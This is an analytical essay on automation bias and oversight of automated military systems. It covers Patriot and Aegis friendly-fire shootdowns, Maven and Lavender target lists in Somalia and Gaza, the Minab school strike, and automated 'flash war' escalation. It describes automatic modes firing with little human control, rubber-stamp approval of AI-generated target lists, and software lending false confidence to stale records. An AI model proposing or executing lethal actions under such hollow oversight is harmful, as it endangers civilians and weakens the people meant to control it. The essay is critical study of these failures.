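A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, from which two people ran engagements in 2003. The software can label a radar track friendly, unknown or hostile, according to a 2024 report on automation bias by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. It uses the track's position, speed and electronic emissions, and checks for a reply to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

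The software also classified the type of object. Patriot batteries in Iraq were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no orders to shoot down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. A friendly aircraft was therefore in most danger if the software misclassified it as a missile.

In semi-automatic mode, the software ranked the threats and an operator had to authorise each launch. In automatic mode, it fired unless an operator stopped it, and the operator could still abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes the automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where the crew could influence an engagement.

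A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s. The Army built Safeguard to stop the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where it has far more objects to tell apart. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too quickly for people to handle every step, and crews switched it on. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but the Army came out of the war confident in the system. By 2002 its guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to CSET.

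### Three incidents in Iraq

In March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and the operators had less than ten seconds to decide. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

The operators' role is not entirely clear. CSET reports that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. According to Hawley, Patriot was in automatic mode when it later shot down the F/A-18, so the engagement a person confirmed was probably the Tornado. If so, having a human in the loop did not help, because the operator had a wrong label for the aircraft and only a few seconds to question it.

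Two days later, a Patriot battery locked on to a US F-16, according to SpaceNews. The Defense Science Board's summary describes the third incident as a US aircraft firing on a Patriot battery mistaken for an enemy missile site. A person made this mistake, though the battery's radar probably prompted it.

As a safeguard, commanders had meanwhile kept the batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before the system could fire. The following week, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, meaning only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

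Patriot's newer interceptor, the PAC-3, uses its own seeker in the last part of its flight. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot. Hawley's 2007 report says the software misclassified the F/A-18, but according to the fuller 2017 account, the software did not misclassify the jet. Better software for telling jets from missiles might have saved the Tornado, but probably not the F/A-18.

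An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, then barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission often took too long to stop a ballistic missile, so the order effectively kept Patriot out of the rest of the war. The restriction did no harm, because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

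### What the 18 per cent means

US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) against friendly aircraft. The Board judged eight of the nine missile intercepts successful and the ninth probably successful. None of the ballistic missiles caused damage or killed anyone, and the Board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success.

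The 18 per cent depends heavily on how few missiles Iraq fired. If it had fired 90 instead of nine, the same two errors would have been about 2 per cent of engagements. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or 20,500 for each friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down. The error was even rarer per opportunity, because the Board estimated that the roughly 60 batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft.

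Two errors were thus compatible with a very low error rate, in line with the earlier base-rate calculation. They would also have been very hard to rule out in advance, because testers would have needed about 61,500 error-free sorties to show that the rate was below one in 20,500 sorties. That is more than the coalition flew in the whole month.

### Why the safeguards failed

Operational tests before the war had revealed the underlying fault, which was that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Developers did not fully fix this in software upgrades, and the warnings did not reach crews' training or procedures, so crews still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The case is therefore evidence that an army may not act on its test results, but poor evidence that automated weapons fail in ways testing cannot reveal.

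The military's IFF system, Mode IV, should have provided a check. The Board found that it "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. A valid reply from the Tornado would have contradicted the missile label. But IFF could not have exposed the false track, because a real ballistic missile would not have replied either.

Other sensors might have exposed the error. But Patriot, Aegis ships and AWACS radar aircraft had no communication links for sharing what they detected and no means of matching tracks from different radars, though commanders tended to assume they shared data. A battery's closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak. Enough other sensors observed eight of the nine real missile engagements to confirm that they succeeded. If the battalion had been able to see within seconds that no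 other radar was tracking the supposed missile, it would have had a strong reason to wait.

Their training left crews badly prepared to notice such things for themselves. The Army's board of inquiry criticised it for "rote drills" that gave little practice in judgement, and called Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. After 1991 the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience, and it often put inexperienced people in key positions. Michael Vane, the general who commissioned Hawley's review, described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Crews had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question.

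Hawley puts little blame on the operators, who did what the Army had taught them. He had warned about the dangers of automation in air defence in a 1992 paper, and a specialist on the Army's investigation later told him it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. That history gives him some reason to see the shootdowns as inevitable, but the Board, which had no such stake, reached similar conclusions about trust and the automatic mode. It also cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, so nobody can say how much each one contributed.

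### What the Army changed

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over engagements, with new software, displays and training. It also proposed safe corridors for returning aircraft. Philip Coyle, a critic of the Patriot's design and a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that operators could have more say without greatly slowing the decision. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, was more worried about changes that would slow future operations, and said the Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives in the war.

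Giving operators more authority would not have been enough. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, describe a "Catch-22" in which an army automates a task because the machine should do it better than people, then expects people to recognise when the machine is wrong. They argue that oversight counts only if the decision to fire rests on the operator's own reasoning. An operator who authorises every shot without such reasoning has no more real control than one who watches the system fire automatically.

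After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army added oversight to engagement decisions and taught trainees how to question the system's classifications, including in scenarios based on those incidents. It also tried out a larger fire coordination centre at battalion level, because it had accepted that two people in a van were no longer enough. When it tested new software and this centre in 2006, friendly fire and the conditions behind it were still "all-too-frequent", and many of the human errors from Iraq reappeared. The crews had not met their training objectives before the test, which makes it hard to tell how much of this was due to the new design.

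In 2017, more than a decade after the shootdowns, Hawley wrote that crews now accepted that Patriot could be wrong, but that their training was not much longer and they still moved on before becoming truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. The Air Force still had to authorise every Patriot shot. This probably protects friendly aircraft better than anything done inside the van, but it sacrifices the quick reaction that the Army wanted from automation.

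### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy had similar automation in Aegis, the radar and missile system on its cruisers and destroyers. Aegis can identify threats and leave the firing to the crew, or it can fire by itself at anything that meets preset criteria while a person watches. According to CSET's comparison, the Army favoured automatic operation, while the Navy preferred to leave decisions to its crews. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode.

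In a 1991 training manual, the Navy also warned crews that their IFF gear might be faulty and advised them to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. But if time was short and no correct reply came, crews were to assume that the contact was an enemy. Under that rule, a friendly pilot with a broken transponder would have been little safer than in front of a Patriot battery.

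The comparison shows that a force can choose how much to rely on the same kind of automation. It does not show that the Navy's choice was safer, because CSET gives no error rates for Aegis. A cruiser also has room for many more people than a Patriot van, so the Army could not simply have adopted the Navy's procedures. The Army tried to provide something like a cruiser's control room on land with its fire coordination centre.

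### The Vincennes

The worst error involving Aegis came in 1988, when the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people aboard, while fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf. According to CSET, Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards the ship.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, the year before. Wills, an analyst interviewed by the American Homefront Project (2025), said that people watching the display believed they were seeing an Iranian F-14 fighter on an attack run. The failure lay at least partly between the display and the people reading it, since the computer had correct data but the crew told the captain something else.

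The case is fair evidence that a person's approval is not enough to prevent mistakes, but it is harder to say what Aegis would have done alone. In its automatic mode, it fires at tracks that meet criteria the crew sets, and a frightened crew might have set them broadly enough to include the airliner. CSET describes a crew that apparently failed to take in the information, so the case does not show that people knowingly reject good advice from machines.

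### The Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024, bad data and bad judgement led the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg to fire at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

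The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and had labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". They then mistook the jets for Houthi cruise missiles, several of which had been fired at the group that night. The ship's IFF system had been failing intermittently without the people on watch knowing, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, the network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble.

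People missed chances to compensate for these faults. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, and its crew had not helped plan that night's operation. After one jet's crew radioed, "Stop shooting at us," the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. By then an order could not have saved the first jet, and the second missile had followed the first within about a minute.

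Investigators held the ship's captain responsible. They found the decision to fire was not "prudent" given the information available, as Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) also reports. The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the error to too little joint training, a lack of cohesion and the crew's failure to speak up forcefully, and does not mention the equipment. But Navy officers told TWZ that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident.

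So a person made the wrong decision, but the automated systems that should have prevented it were also failing. The incident repeated two of the main problems from 2003, unreliable IFF and a poor shared picture. The service had long taught its crews to be sceptical, but that helps only if they know what to be sceptical about. There is little reason to think that an automatic mode would have held fire, since it would have depended on the same faulty data.

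The Navy's record in the Red Sea looks better than Patriot's in Iraq, but comparing the two reveals little about which way of using automation works better. Houthi forces had tried to attack Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023, and the known friendly-fire errors from that period are the Gettysburg's two shots. However, the ships did not fire at every threat, and Patriot batteries in Iraq faced fewer missiles among more friendly flights.

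### Aircraft lost over the Gulf in 2026

The US lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, though all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", so the incident at first looked like another failure of ground-based air defence. The next day, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the incident who suspected that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. TWZ relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single fighter had shot down all three.

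If that is right, the most likely explanation is pilot error. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that an allied pilot should first check for an IFF reply and then look at the aircraft, and that an F-15E is hard to confuse with an Iranian aircraft. Kuwaiti forces were on edge because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before. But nobody has publicly established whether the F-15Es' IFF systems were on, or what the Kuwaiti pilot saw. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury*, which includes losses reported in September, lists the three aircraft as lost to friendly fire but doesn't give a cause.

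On 4 December 2026, an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz after Iran launched drones and missiles at ships in the area. The pilot ejected safely. *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) reports that a full investigation is under way and that the Pentagon now calls such events "incorrect targeting" instead of friendly fire. Neither this loss nor the one over Kuwait is yet evidence for or against automation.

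### What carries over to machine learning

Patriot in 2003 followed written rules, so the shootdowns cannot show how often a learned model would mistake a jet for a missile. Such a model might do better, especially if it could combine data from several radars. Before 2007, developers were already proposing more artificial intelligence to fix Patriot's classification errors. Hawley objected that this would not solve the larger problem, which was that the crew and the software together were unreliable. For example, the tactical director did not realize that making a launcher ready would fire it, and even a perfect classifier would not have corrected that misunderstanding.

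The crews' behaviour is probably the part of these cases that applies most directly to AI systems. They trusted a label that was usually right, had seconds to question it and lacked other information. None of this depended on how the software produced the label. The experiments on automation bias also support this, though their participants saw far more errors than a Patriot crew would.

Brittleness also predates machine learning. Hawley called Patriot's written rules brittle because they handled ambiguous situations badly, and the Army worsened the problem by using a mode designed for the edge of space in crowded skies. Learned models have the same weakness, but engineers can at least trace how a written rule produced a label, which makes it easier to teach a crew when to doubt the label.

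Hawley still thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against large numbers of ballistic missiles, when operators who insist on checking everything could be overwhelmed. His main conditions are that crews accept that the system can be wrong, practise on difficult cases and build up trust through experience of where it works. The last condition is harder to meet when the software changes often, because a crew may spend a year learning which targets confuse the system and then find that retraining the software has changed them.

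## AI-assisted target lists in Somalia, Gaza and Iran

Target lists ought to be easier to supervise than air defence, because the attacking side sets the schedule. Officers choosing buildings or people to attack can usually take longer than the ten seconds a Patriot crew may have to question a label. The public evidence on whether target lists are in fact easier to supervise comes mainly from US strikes in Somalia, Israel's war in Gaza and the US-Israeli war on Iran. People approved the attacks in all three, but critics say that some of those approvals meant little.

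A target list can lead to a wrong attack because of a machine error, a data error or an empty approval, and often more than one is involved. A machine error is a wrong conclusion from sound data, as when software mistakes a shepherd for a gunman. A data error is a false or outdated record that the software processes correctly. An empty approval is a signature from someone who made no check that could have exposed the mistake. Better recognition software prevents only machine errors, and extra review time helps only if the reviewer has other information to check the proposed target against.

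### From sensor feeds to a proposed target

In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian harm, Shabibi (2026) explains that Project Maven's developers trained recognition algorithms on huge amounts of drone video and other imagery, and that the military then ran them on live feeds to mark people and vehicles. The Maven Smart System combines these detections with radar, satellite pictures and text.

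Some target proposals start when an algorithm detects an object, such as a vehicle, in drone video, and an analyst then decides whether it is hostile. After US strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. Airwars describes this as the first time the US military publicly said so about individual strikes.

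Other proposed targets come from a database. Analysts may record a barracks years before a war, and software later retrieves the entry, ranks it against others and suggests a weapon. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, maintains such a list, which the United States has compiled over decades, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

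What a reviewer can check depends on the kind of proposal:

| Proposal | What a quick look can confirm | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in drone video | The vehicle is there | Who is inside |
| Building in a target database | A building stands at the coordinates | Whether it still has the listed use |
| Person with a high score | Name and sex | Whether the person is a fighter |

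A correct detection by Maven may have led to an attack on civilians during a US raid in Syria in October 2019. Special forces were attacking the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and had most of their surveillance trained on it. Maven detected a vehicle in the nearby village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle but it was a mistake to treat it as a threat. The public record does not show what the commander knew when making that decision.

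### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, at an air base that US special forces used. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes from the two years before that date and the two years after. The Intercept published the same analysis in November 2026 as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The figures below, except for the calculated row, come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article.

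| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. Maven may still have contributed to the increase in strikes, because one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. Software that makes more strikes possible can add to civilian deaths even if the average strike is no less accurate.

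The higher toll per strike is weak evidence by itself. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a gap between the two rates at least this large about one time in four. A few strikes with many victims can also shift the average number of deaths considerably.

The rules for strikes changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia an area of "active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. For most of the Obama years, commanders could attack suspected members of the militant group al-Shabab only if they judged those people a threat to the United States. The new directive let commanders kill anyone they deemed a member, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign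 In Somalia*. The Intercept (2019) reported that it also required less vetting by other agencies. The administration let lower-level commanders approve strikes, and the military began to rely more on private contractors.

These changes make it hard to isolate the effect of AI, though their timing doesn't perfectly match the difference between the periods before and after Maven either. The directive came about nine months before Maven, so the "before" period includes strikes under both strict and loose rules. Amnesty International counted 34 US strikes in 2017 after the directive. If its count is comparable with Airwars', roughly half of the 64 strikes before Maven took place under the looser rules. The rule change would then explain less of the difference than it first appears to, although commanders may have taken time to use their new freedom.

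A better test would divide the strikes into three periods, with breaks in March and December 2017. A jump in harm per strike after March would suggest that the rules were responsible, while a jump after December would suggest Maven or something else that changed that winter. With so few strikes, only a large jump would stand out. Comparing strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't would be better still, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which were which. The Intercept article concedes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

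It is also unclear how much the troops in Somalia used the software. According to Kraus, special operators there disconnected the first version, so it may have contributed nothing during part of the "after" period. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Katrina Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. His remark suggests careless practice at least as much as faulty recognition by the software.

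The Somalia analysis therefore cannot show that any particular death resulted from a machine error, a data error or an approval given without real review. It is more useful for challenging the claim that AI has made air strikes more precise. Shabibi found no evidence of that in Somalia, though looser rules could have hidden a modest improvement.

Official figures are little help in counting civilian deaths. In 2019 US Africa Command said that more than 100 strikes since 2017 had killed no civilians. The same day, Amnesty alleged 14 civilian deaths in five strikes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that in 2025 the command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm. Researchers will therefore have even less official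 information about the current campaign than about the strikes of 2018 and 2019.

### Twenty seconds per name in Gaza

The evidence for Gaza comes from people who say they did the reviewing. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war Lavender, the system that scores people on how likely they are to be militants, marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

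According to the officers, the army adopted Lavender's lists after its staff checked several hundred names by hand and judged about 90 per cent of them correct. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target and reviewing dozens a day, with "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". For people the system had marked as junior militants, the main check was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups' fighters are men. The officers said nobody required them to examine the raw intelligence behind a name.

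If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who were not militants, and an officer approving 50 names a day would approve about five wrong ones. Errors this frequent are not especially hard to find, unlike the one-in-1,000 errors of a more accurate system, but checking a target's sex could reveal few of them. The people Lavender reportedly misidentified as fighters included police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name, and many of them would have been men. The check could catch the error if a fighter's wife was using his old phone, but not if his brother was.

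At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. Proper reviews of half an hour each would have taken 18,500 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work for one person. A team of 100 officers working 40-hour weeks could have finished in about five weeks. Commanders who wanted to bomb thousands of people's homes within days would have had to accept a much shorter list.

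The 90 per cent figure is uncertain. A sample of several hundred can estimate the true rate to within about three or four percentage points, but only if the checkers could tell who was a militant and the army kept the same standard afterwards. The officers told Abraham that the army sometimes defined militants more broadly, and that the system then listed more police officers and civil defence workers.

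The Israeli military denies much of this account. In its published response, it said it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and the military's own directives.

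Some of these statements are compatible with the officers' accounts. A tool that cross-references intelligence can still produce a ranking, and officers may not have carried out the independent examination that the directive requires. The military could help resolve the dispute by publishing how long reviews took and how many names officers rejected. If a tenth of the names were wrong and officers rejected hardly any, the reviews missed most of the errors.

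If the testimony is accurate, Lavender's use in Gaza involved both machine errors and approvals given without real review. The testimony deserves weight because the officers were describing their own conduct unflatteringly. But six people cannot establish how common the practice was across the army or how long it lasted. The experiments in which Israeli personnel distrusted AI do not contradict the testimony, because people can be ordered to accept a list despite their doubts.

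### A thousand targets in a day

US and Israeli forces struck a target in Iran about every 86 seconds on the first day. Many people worked at once, so the number of reviewers needed is a more useful measure than the time between strikes. Reviewing each of 1,000 targets for 30 minutes would take 500 hours, or about 21 people working for 24 hours without a break.

| Review of each target | Total work | Reviewers working 24 hours without a break | People on eight-hour shifts |
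|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1, with time to spare | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 4 | 11 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 21 | 63 |
| 30 minutes by each of three specialists | 1,500 hours | 63 | 188 |

These numbers are small for a force of tens of thousands of people. The pace of the first day did not rule out a half-hour review of every target, and officers could have done much of the work beforehand because buildings do not move. The number of qualified reviewers the military had matters more. A hypothetical team of ten civilian-harm specialists spending 30 minutes on each target could review only 160 in an eight-hour shift, or 16 per cent of the list.

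The pace later slowed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days, an average of about 342 a day, or one every four minutes. At that rate, seven people on duty at all times could have spent almost half an hour reviewing each target.

### The school in Minab

The attack on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school came on the morning of 28 February 2026, a few hours into the war. It is well established that missiles hit the school and killed many children, but the death toll varies by source. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported at least 175 dead in March. The lowest of the main counts, 157, comes from a UN fact-finding mission that reported in September, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

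| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, March | At least 175, including scores of young schoolchildren |
| UN and Iranian officials, March (Livingstone) | At least 168, more than 100 of them under 12 |
| Arms Control Association | More than 170, mostly students |
| UN communication, July (EconoTimes) | At least 168, from information received |
| UN fact-finding mission, September (EconoTimes) | 157, including 123 children |

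The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. In March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the matter was under investigation and that "we never target civilians". But the Arms Control Association notes that US officials told The New York Times the military's own inquiry had found the United States responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

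The UN mission concluded that a US air strike had hit the school with two cruise missiles. It found reasonable grounds to believe that this was the war crime of "making a civilian object the object of an attack". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission's experts also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

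According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission found that the United States had targeted the building intentionally, and it rejected the explanation that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. This does not show that the people who chose the target knew it was a school, because they could have relied on a record that wrongly labelled it as military. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such a mistake may not excuse them, because the failure to take precautions was so plain that it is hard to deny that they at least knowingly accepted the risk of an unlawful attack.

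### How the building stayed on the list

Anyone could have seen from recent pictures that the building was a school. According to Just Security, after it was separated from the base, its watchtowers were removed and it was given three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and walls decorated in blue and pink. The school's online presence also went back years.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) supplied Central Command with an outdated target record that still coded the building as part of the military installation. Officers at Central Command reportedly used the record to create the coordinates without checking it against current images. The site was part of a naval base, and Iran's navy had long been a lower priority for the agency than missiles, China or North Korea, according to The New York Times (2026). That may partly explain why the record was out of date.

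Bloomberg's investigation of September 2026, which drew on officials familiar with the Pentagon inquiry, found that at least some analysts had identified signs of civilian use. Chennamkulath (2026) reports in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that their information did not reach the main targeting database. This is consistent with The Decoder's account of an analyst's note that went unnoticed and systems that were not connected. The full inquiry is unpublished, but several news organisations with their own sources describe an outdated record, so the data error is the best-supported part of the explanation.

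People can make this kind of error without AI. In 1999 an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military supply office, and the databases meant to catch such errors did not show that the embassy had moved there.

Bloomberg also reported that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the Minab site before the strike, and linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Such specialists would have been well placed to notice a playground and public entrances. The report does not establish that they would have reviewed this target in time, but it suggests that the military had weakened one of the checks meant to catch old data.

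### What part Maven played

The role of AI is more disputed. According to EconoTimes' summary of Bloomberg's investigation, people involved in the review said Maven had listed the school among its recommended targets for the first day, and some Central Command personnel had trusted its recommendations too much. The software had cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

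Semafor's sources blamed people. Former military leaders told it that the base would have been a deliberate target, which planners choose in advance from intelligence and satellite images. Military lawyers scrutinise the list of such targets, and human reviewers would have looked at them again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Semafor reported that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets instead. But the former leaders described how the process normally works, while Bloomberg's sources knew about the inquiry into what happened.

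Both accounts may be right. An old list could have supplied the target, and Maven could have recommended it again from the same record. A reviewer might then have mistaken the recommendation for independent confirmation. If so, the software made an outdated record look more reliable than it was, and the shorter process left less time to check it.

Reports also differ on which software the accusations concern. Early reports focused on Claude, the language model of the American company Anthropic. Defense One (2026) explains that Claude was only one part of the larger Maven system at Central Command. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder, however, citing earlier reports, says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets within Maven on the first day. The Asser Institute, citing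 The New York Times, adds that the Minab attack did not necessarily involve the Claude-powered tools.

The companies' statements leave most of this open. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true in the narrow sense that Maven processed the record as designed, but it would not answer the complaint that a system for combining sources should have warned its users when the record and recent images disagreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported that month.

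David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, also said in October that he believed a person had made the decision. Few of the critics dispute that. Oliverio reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, and Bloomberg's account the following week described a possible example. If that account is accurate, the data at Minab contained an error and the approval was inadequate in at least one respect, because nobody compared the building's label with a current picture of it. There is no public evidence that software misread an image.

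The Pentagon's findings might settle whether reviewers examined the target and what they saw. In a letter on 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to say by 26 October when the findings would be released. On 15 October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold them back until after the midterm elections. EconoTimes reported that the Pentagon had not announced a release date as of 23 October.

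### Central Command's changes

Central Command has responded to Minab by increasing both human review and its use of AI. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven software, according to The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The command has also added more publicly available information, which could reveal a school's website, for example, and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

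AI can help people check an AI-assisted target list by comparing every record with recent images and flagging the doubtful ones. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets have outdated records, and that the software flags nine of them along with 5 per cent of the other 990. Reviewers would then have about 59 targets to examine. At half an hour each, this would take about 29 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000 targets, so reviewers could spend much longer on each flagged target without exceeding 500 hours.

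The tenth outdated record would still get through, and reviewers might trust it more because the tool gave no warning. Automation bias applies to a checking tool as much as to the tool that proposed the target. The check also works only if it uses evidence from outside the database that produced the proposal. At Minab, recent satellite images and the school's online presence would have provided such evidence, so the tool would have had a good chance of catching the error. It would be much less likely to detect civilian use that can't be seen from above and isn't recorded online, such as displaced families sheltering in a house.

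Maven still cannot correct an outdated entry in the military's authoritative databases. If an analyst removes a school from one day's list and nobody changes the underlying record, the school may reappear on the next list.

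## Escalation when automated systems react to one another

When a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, nobody fired back, because the victims were allies. If the aircraft had belonged to a country with automated weapons, the same mistake might have started an exchange. Some analysts call the worst case a "flash war", in which one side's system misreads an act and responds, the other side's system responds to that, and several rounds pass before either command understands the first. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists this among the common fears about military AI, along with planners relying on brittle recommendations they can't inspect. CNAS, a Washington think tank, warned in 2021 that people might lose control of escalation if combat outpaces them.

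There is no known case of a flash war. The argument for taking the risk seriously rests on the mechanism itself, an analogy with financial markets, and war games.

### How a misreading grows

Suppose countries A and B each have automated missile batteries along a shared border. A's soldiers fire warning shots, and B's software labels the shots an attack. Each system takes 5 seconds to detect an attack and fire at its source, and each missile takes 40 seconds to land. An officer on either side needs 5 minutes to find out what happened.

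| Time after the warning shots | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 s | B fires at A |
| 45 s | B's missile lands |
| 50 s | A fires back |
| 90 s | A's missile lands |
| 95 s | B fires again |
| 140 to 275 s | The two sides fire four more times |
| 300 s | The officers finish reviewing the warning shots |

By then the two sides have launched seven attacks, and six have landed. B's officer may correctly conclude that the warning shots were harmless, but this no longer settles anything, because A really has attacked B in the meantime. In general:

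*attacks launched before the review ends ≈ review time ÷ (machine's reaction time + weapon's travel time)*

With jamming or cyberattacks, the travel time is close to zero, so the same five minutes would allow about 60 attacks.

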